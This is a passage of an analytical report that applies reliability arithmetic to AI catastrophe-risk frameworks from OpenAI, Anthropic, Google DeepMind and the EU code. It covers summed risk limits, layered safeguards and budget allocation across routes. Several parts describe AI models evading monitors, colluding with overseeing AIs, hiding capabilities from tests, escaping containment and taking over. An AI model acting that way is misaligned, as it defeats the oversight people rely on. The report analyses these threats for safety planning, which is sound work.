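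Even if every company follows its rules, the risks those rules accept can still add up. If each of n routes to catastrophe may have a probability of up to e, the total probability is at most n × e. This limit holds however the routes are correlated, because adding the probabilities counts every catastrophe at least once. If four routes each have a risk of 1 percent, the total is between 1 and 4 percent, and it is 3.9 percent if they are independent. If five companies each release a model with those four risks, the total could reach 20 percent, or 18 percent if all the risks are independent.

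The EU code comes closest to limiting total risk. Developers must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin. But they choose their own criteria, and the code sets no maximum and gives no method for combining the risks.

The company frameworks set no maximum for total risk either. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk and adds safety margins, but its governance framework has no step for combining the results. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models." These reports help when a company releases several models that are each acceptable but together pose a large risk. They do not cover other companies' models.

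OpenAI does consider other companies' models, partly as a reason to relax its own requirements, which it may do for a given risk if another developer releases a model that poses that risk without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because reducing the risk from OpenAI's model is less valuable when the risk from a rival's model is high, as with overdetermined catastrophes.

Every company could use the others' carelessness as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this. To weaken its safeguards, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies with this clause could not both invoke it in response to each other, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other.

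### Why a limit on the total would work differently

When a company limits each category of risk separately, the total risk it permits depends on how it divides the categories. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version of the framework merges the misalignment and AI research categories. If each category were allowed a risk of up to 1 percent, this merger would lower the permitted total by one percentage point, and splitting a category would raise it, without any change in the models. A limit on total risk would not depend on the categories.

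A limit on total risk can also be cheaper to meet than a separate limit on each route. Suppose two routes each start with a risk of 8 percent, and each halving costs $30 million on the first route and $10 million on the second. Reducing both risks to 1 percent takes three halvings on each route and costs $120 million. If the company only has to keep the sum of the two risks to 2 percent or less, it can leave 1.5 percent on the first route and 0.5 percent on the second, for about $112 million. When the cost per halving is constant on each route, the cheapest plan divides the permitted risk between the routes in proportion to those costs.

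However, a total limit requires the company to estimate a probability for every route. An error in one estimate would then affect how much risk the company allowed on the other routes, which separate limits prevent. A regulator could use both, setting a maximum for each route and a maximum for the total that is lower than their sum.

### Several safeguards against one risk

For each risk, OpenAI's procedure resembles the model of routes and layers. Its staff identify the plausible ways an AI model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform.

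For example, OpenAI may protect against malicious users with a model that refuses to help, monitoring that catches misuse when the model does help, or access limited to people it trusts. To protect against a misaligned model, it may rely on the model's values, its obedience, human and AI oversight, or a design that leaves the model without the means to do harm. OpenAI describes monitoring users as a defense for cases where refusal has failed. The reliability of monitoring should also be measured on those cases, as with the conditional probabilities that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply.

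Anthropic's 2024 plan for preventing misuse has four layers, each meant to catch what earlier ones miss:

- controls on who can use the model with which safeguards
- filters that check questions and answers in real time
- slower, more thorough monitoring of the model's answers
- detection of new ways around the safeguards, followed by quick repairs

Two safeguards used together can still be in series. In one version of the third layer, a cheap AI model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. For detection, the models are in series because an attack is caught only if both recognize it. If the cheap model flags 90 percent of attacks and the capable one recognizes 95 percent of those, together they catch 85.5 percent. If both models checked everything and either could raise the alarm, they would be in parallel and catch 99.5 percent, assuming independence. Anthropic's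 arrangement catches fewer attacks, but it saves money and should reduce false alarms.

### Safeguards from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies defense in depth to three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and reviews each model before it moves to the next stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted these measures after models escaped containment earlier that year, and that one of them was unmonitored at the time because OpenAI had underestimated it.

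The two reviews are in parallel, since a dangerous model is released to the public only if both miss the danger. But the three stages are in series, because a model can also do harm before release. Even a perfect review before release would not prevent harm in the first two stages.

OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Detection and the halt are in series, because somebody has to notice a problem before giving the order. Detection may take much longer, since the monitoring OpenAI announced in August was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A faster halt would therefore save little time unless alerts also came sooner. A training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

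OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

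### Evidence about joint failures

None of these rules specifically requires evidence that safeguards fail independently. OpenAI sets a performance target for each safeguard, but two safeguards can both meet their targets and still fail on the same attacks.

Some requirements come close to covering joint failures, in which several safeguards fail together. The EU code requires developers to consider whether someone could get around their safeguards. OpenAI may pay outsiders to attack its safeguards, and if they attack the whole set at once, the results will include joint failures. OpenAI is also studying whether models could undermine the safeguards placed on them, for example by colluding with the AI that oversees them. If a model with High or Critical capabilities could do this, OpenAI must take that into account when it argues that the model is safe.

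A more direct requirement would be for companies to report how many of the attacks that beat one safeguard also beat the next, which they could do with tests they already run. The figures would expose some of the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai describe, though they would not show that the safeguards could withstand an attacker who adapts.

Capability thresholds introduce another source of common-cause failure. If the tests wrongly place a model below a threshold, the company may leave out all the safeguards the threshold would have required. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, a missed model always causes harm, and the full set of safeguards fails 1 percent of the time. The probability of harm from a dangerous model is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. Halving the safeguards' failure rate lowers this only to 5.5 percent, while halving the tests'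 miss rate lowers it to 3.5 percent.

The problem is worst for loss of control. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's second tier for this risk is that it can reliably evade detection by many kinds of tests. Such a model might be able to hide the ability that should trigger stronger safeguards.

Companies try to allow for errors in capability tests. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better testing methods might reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as above a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. Safeguards that do not depend on the test result still work when the test is wrong.

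### Routes that a framework leaves out

If a route that nobody tracks has probability u of leading to catastrophe, the probability of survival is at most 1 − u, however well companies block the other routes.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. To be listed, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers required solutions from society as a whole.

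OpenAI kept its other safeguards against persuasion, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. But a high score on a persuasion test could no longer block a release under the framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about whether to set a threshold and added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

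OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its governance framework in 2026, as one of the four risks in the EU code. The code requires measurable tiers for each risk, but OpenAI has published none for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is a reasonable argument about which safeguard to use, but it leaves no clear test of manipulation risk for deciding whether to release a model.

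Suppose that three tracked routes each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that manipulation, which is not tracked, has a 5 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the survival probability is 0.99³ × 0.95, or 92.2 percent. Eliminating all three tracked risks would raise it to 95 percent. Cutting only the risk from manipulation to 2 percent would raise it slightly more, to 95.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative. If manipulation is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, leaving it untracked adds little risk.

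Neither OpenAI framework has a separate category for seizure of power by a small group, which is route C in the running example. The rules on cyberattacks and manipulation cover some methods such a group might use, but not gaining power by legal means or replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI.

### The case for separate thresholds

Companies have practical reasons for assessing each risk separately, since different risks require different tests and experts. For instance, OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a list for further research. It plans to consult the US government about stronger safeguards for these risks.

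The safeguards differ too. Refusals and user monitoring can prevent misuse for biological weapons, while the High level for self-improvement requires only protection against theft and other security controls. Safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing its most capable models need, so requiring it for harmless models would waste money. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument for reserving its strictest measures for the most severe threats.

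These are good reasons to test risks separately, but they do not rule out adding up the results. Measurability is also a questionable criterion for choosing which risks to track. In a series system the weakest component matters most, and that may be the protection against the risk that is hardest to measure. OpenAI's list for further research helps, but no risk on it has its own threshold that could stop a release.

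Measurable thresholds still involve judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The review of Google DeepMind's framework approves of most of the latest changes, but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Adding up the risks would not solve that problem, because a company could underestimate the total as easily as the individual risks.

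The risks also affect one another. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring and containment, which could weaken its defenses against every other risk. The rules for High cyber capability partly account for this by requiring safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company.

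## One budget across several routes and their layers

A company with a limit on total risk still has to decide which safeguards to buy, and one budget has to cover every layer on every route to catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues modeled the layers against a single risk and left the problem of dividing a budget across several risks and their layers to later research.

In the running example, takeover by a misaligned AI (route A) gets through with probability 0.4, misuse for a biological weapon (route B) with probability 0.2, and seizure of power by a small group (route C) with probability 0.02. The survival probability is 0.470.

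### The odds rule

Let P be the probability that a given route gets through, which is the product of its layers' failure probabilities. Suppose some spending cuts one layer's failure probability by a fraction x. The product falls by the same fraction, whichever layer it was, so the probability that the route stays shut rises from 1 − P to 1 − P + xP. The other routes do not change, so the survival probability becomes

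S × (1 + x × P/(1 − P))

The gain is S × x × P/(1 − P), where P/(1 − P) is the odds of catastrophe by that route. These odds are 0.667 for route A, 0.25 for route B and 0.020 for route C. Since S is the same for every measure, a given proportional cut is worth most on the route with the highest odds. The rule is therefore to weight routes by their odds and, within a route, to buy the cheapest proportional cut. This derivation is original to this report, though similar results appear in the literature.

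Halving the failure probability of any one layer on route A raises the probability of survival from 0.470 to 0.627. Doing the same on route B raises it to 0.529, and on route C to 0.475.

| Layer | Failure probability | Gain from halving it | Gain from cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, weaker | 0.8 | 15.7 points | 0.39 points |
| Route A, stronger | 0.5 | 15.7 points | 0.63 points |
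| Route B, weaker | 0.5 | 5.9 points | 0.24 points |
| Route B, stronger | 0.4 | 5.9 points | 0.29 points |
| Route C, weaker | 0.2 | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Route C, stronger | 0.1 | 0.5 points | 0.10 points |

The last column gives Birnbaum importance. By that measure, the best target is the strongest layer on the weakest route. This combines the advice for series and parallel systems.

Criticality importance is a reliability engineering measure suited to proportional cuts. It multiplies a component's Birnbaum importance by the component's failure probability and divides by the failure probability of the whole system. PTC's software manual *Criticality Importance* explains that engineers adjust Birnbaum's measure because it can rank a very unlikely event highly, and such an event may be hard to make any less likely. A layer's criticality importance equals its route's odds times S/(1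 − S). Both layers of route A score 0.59, those of route B 0.22 and those of route C 0.02.

A forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, gives nearly the same rule for choosing which risk to work on. It measures a career by the percentage points it removes from a risk, and values each point in proportion to 1/(1 − P). If AI has a 90 percent chance of ending the world and biological risks have a 10 percent chance, a person must remove nine times as many points from the biological risks to do as much good. If the person could instead cut either risk by the same proportion, working on AI would be 81 times as valuable. Ord's formula gives the same ratio for eliminating the two risks, since elimination is a proportional cut of 100 percent.

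Measuring improvements proportionally also changes the argument about small risks. Elga agreed that baseline survival makes only a modest difference when every risk is below 10 percent, but he was comparing equal absolute improvements. With risks of 2 and 1 percent, the same absolute reduction is worth about 1 percent more when applied to the larger risk, while the same proportional reduction is worth about twice as much. Whether small risks deserve attention according to their size therefore depends on whether a typical project reduces a risk by a given number of percentage points or by a given fraction.

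### Spending the money in order

Suppose halving the failure probability of a route's cheaper layer always costs $20 million on route A, $10 million on route B and $5 million on route C. Then none of the budget goes to the more expensive layers. The overall probability of survival is the product of the probabilities of surviving each route, so the best next purchase is the one that raises the logarithm of that overall probability most per dollar.

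| Next halving | Total spent | Route A | Route B | Route C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.470 |
| Route A | $20 million | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.627 |
| Route B | $30 million | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.706 |
| Route A | $50 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.794 |
| Route B | $60 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.838 |
| Route A | $80 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.884 |
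| Route B | $90 million | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.908 |
| Route C | $95 million | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.917 |

Each row shows the best way to spend that budget in whole halvings. With $60 million, spending everything on route A would give a survival probability of only 0.745, and spending $20 million on each route would give 0.759. Route C has the cheapest halvings, but it gets no money until the other two routes have each had three halvings.

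If money can also buy fractions of a halving, the best plan spends until the odds of each funded route getting through, divided by the cost of a halving on that route, are equal. When halvings cost the same everywhere, all the funded routes have the same probability of getting through. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, similarly predict that because a person can die only once, people concentrate on the most immediate causes of death and tend to equalize the risks.

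### Complements across routes, substitutes within one

Halving one layer on every route raises survival by 24.2 percentage points, to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.713. The three separate gains add up to only 22.0 points.

The difference arises because blocking route B achieves nothing if route A gets through anyway. Halving the failure probability of one layer on route A raises the probability that the route stays shut from 0.6 to 0.8. Blocking route B then prevents catastrophe a third more often, so the same improvement to one of its layers gains 7.8 points instead of 5.9. Economists call such measures complements because each does more good when the other is in place.

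Two measures on the same route are substitutes. The first halving on route A gains 15.7 points and the second gains 7.8, whether it improves the same layer or the other one. A funder who learns that someone else has just strengthened a layer on route A therefore has more reason to work on routes B and C and less to work on A.

The complementarity is small when the risks are small. If each of the three routes were a tenth as likely to get through, the combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains by only about 0.02 percentage points.

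Public health programs offer some evidence that complementarity occurs in practice as well as in the arithmetic. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) studied the United Nations' immunization program and found that protection against one disease also reduced deaths from causes with no biological link to it. They attribute this to behavior, since a person who is less likely to die of one disease has more to gain from avoiding the others. They argue that judging a program only by its target disease can therefore greatly understate its effect. Chang later found that the result holds only under certain conditions, without which some health investments become substitutes.

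Governments might react similarly to AI risks. If they became more confident of avoiding takeover by a misaligned AI, they would have more reason to prevent biological attacks. But they might also relax after succeeding on one route, and the formula cannot predict which would happen.

Even when measures have complementary benefits, some may not be worth their cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two future catastrophes that would each halve society's consumption. Society would give up at most 40 percent of its consumption to avert either one alone, and at most 60 percent to avert both. If averting each costs 35 percent, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the best choice is to avert just one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and makes the second sacrifice hurt more.

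That result concerns the cost of very large projects, so it is compatible with complementary gains in survival. But the two models differ on the effect of a second catastrophe. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a second catastrophe raises what society would pay to avert the first from 33 to 40 percent of consumption, because it would leave people poorer and make each remaining dollar matter more. A second catastrophe that would leave nobody alive instead lowers the value of averting the first.

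### Layers that guard several routes

Some measures protect against many dangers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of restricting access to dangerous information, which could stop many malicious groups whatever they planned to attack.

For AI, one candidate is securing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring. Good security might therefore stop a terrorist from stealing a model, and stop a misaligned AI from copying itself to computers elsewhere.

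Suppose that a new shared layer works half the time, independently of the existing layers, and blocks every route when it works. The survival probability is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.735

Three separate new layers, one for each route and each failing half the time, would give 0.713. On average, 0.31 routes are open with either the shared layer or the separate ones. But when the shared layer fails, it fails on all three routes, so open routes coincide more often and more futures have none. One open route is enough for catastrophe, so a second one in the same future does no further harm.

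Correlation between the routes helps because they are in series, but correlation among the layers of one route does harm. Huseby and Dahl conclude that wrongly assuming independence in a system with both series and parallel parts could cause an error in either direction. A shared layer therefore helps only if its failures do not also coincide with those of the other layers on each route.

The shared layer in the example gains 26.5 points and halving a layer on route A alone gains 15.7, so it would be worth paying up to about 1.7 times as much for the shared layer. This assumes the shared layer applies to every route, which is generous for model weight security. An AI could do harm from inside the developer's own computers, a terrorist could misuse a model through an ordinary account, and a group that already controlled the developer would not need to steal the weights.

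If security, when it works, removed only half of each route's probability, the probability of survival would be 0.5 × 0.713 + 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.592, which is worse than halving a single layer on route A. Security would have to remove about 63 percent of each route's probability to do as well. A funder should therefore ask how much of each route a broad measure covers before paying more for it.

The advantage of coinciding failures also depends on each catastrophe being final. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. If humanity could recover from a biological attack or an attempted takeover alone, a shared layer that let both through together could be worse than separate layers that failed at different times.

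### Backing up each route or preparing a second plan

A planner who can afford a complete set of spare safeguards can use each spare to back up one part of the existing plan, or combine the spares into a second plan that takes over if the first fails. Huseby and Dahl prove that backing up each part is always at least as good as building a second plan, a result reliability theorists call the Barlow–Proschan principle.

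Suppose there are three routes, and a safeguard blocks each with probability 0.8. A single plan works with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The two uses of a second set of equally good, independent safeguards compare as follows:

- Backing up each route: (1 − 0.2²)³ = 0.885
- Preparing a second complete plan: 1 − (1 − 0.512)² = 0.762

If either complete plan works, every route has at least one working safeguard, so backing up each route works too. The reverse is false because the first plan might fail only on route A and the second only on route B. Both plans then fail, although every route has a working safeguard. This argument covers every combination of failures, so it does not require the failures to be independent.

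In the running example, backing up each route with a copy of its layers gives a survival probability of 0.806, while adding a second complete plan gives 0.720. Huseby and Dahl show that duplicating each component of a parallel system is equivalent to duplicating the whole system, so within a single route it makes no difference whether the layers are copied individually or as a group.

The comparison assumes that safeguards from different plans work together. A backup against biological misuse is useful only if people can add it without abandoning the rest of the first plan. Switching to a backup can also fail. Even if a complete second plan could always take over, backing up each route separately would still be better as long as each switch to a separate backup worked at least 71 percent of the time.

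A single measure, such as a ban on advanced AI, might back up the whole first plan by blocking all three routes. If the ban worked with probability 0.8, adding it to the first plan would raise the probability of success to 1 − 0.2 × 0.488 = 0.902, slightly better than adding the three separate backups. If it had to succeed separately on each route, the probability would be only 0.762, the same as with a second complete plan. Before relying on any fallback strategy, a planner should find out how many things must go right for it to work.

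### When the ranking changes

In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand recommends importance measures for coarsely ranking components. The odds rule should be used just as cautiously, because several of its inputs can change the ranking.

The simplest is cost. A small proportional cut on route A is the best investment unless it costs more than 2.67 times as much as the same cut on route B, or about 33 times as much as the same cut on route C. If each halving on route A had cost $30 million instead of $20 million, route A would have come second to route B in the spending plan above.

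A route that is almost certain to get through has very high odds. If route B got through with probability 0.95, its odds would be 19, and halving the failure probability of one of its layers would gain 28.5 times as much as doing the same on route A. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a probability close to 100 percent may be much harder to halve. Suppose that route B's two layers are equally weak and that a unit of effort halves the odds that a layer fails, instead of the probability. One unit on route B would then gain only about twice as much as one on the stronger layer of route A. The case for working on a nearly hopeless route therefore depends mostly on how much a unit of effort reduces the chance that one of its layers fails.

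Dependent layers can make a route look easier to improve than it is. Halving a layer on route A beats halving one on route B only if it removes at least 19 percent of route A's probability. With independent layers it removes 50 percent. Suppose instead that a shared cause defeats both of route A's layers with probability 0.3, and that separate failures account for the remaining 0.1. The best target is then the shared cause:

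| Improvement | Survival |
|---|---|
| Halve the probability of route A's shared cause | 0.571 |
| Halve one layer on route B | 0.529 |
| Halve one layer's separate failures on route A | 0.510 |

In the career-choice model, a planner can replace each unknown probability with its average if the uncertainties are independent. The planner has to average the probabilities before converting to odds. If route A is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the correct odds are 0.667. Averaging the two odds instead would give 1.22 and make the route look almost twice as important.

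A commenter on that model doubted that the uncertainties are independent, since facts such as civilization's ability to recover affect several risks. Such correlation can strengthen the case for spending on the worst route. Suppose the probabilities of routes A and B are either 0.1 and 0.05 or 0.7 and 0.35, with each pair equally likely. The averages are the same as before, but halving the failure probability of a layer on route A now reduces total risk 3.7 times as much as doing so on route B, up from 2.67 times. Most of the benefit of either measure comes in the higher-risk case, where route A would usually lead to catastrophe even if route B were blocked.
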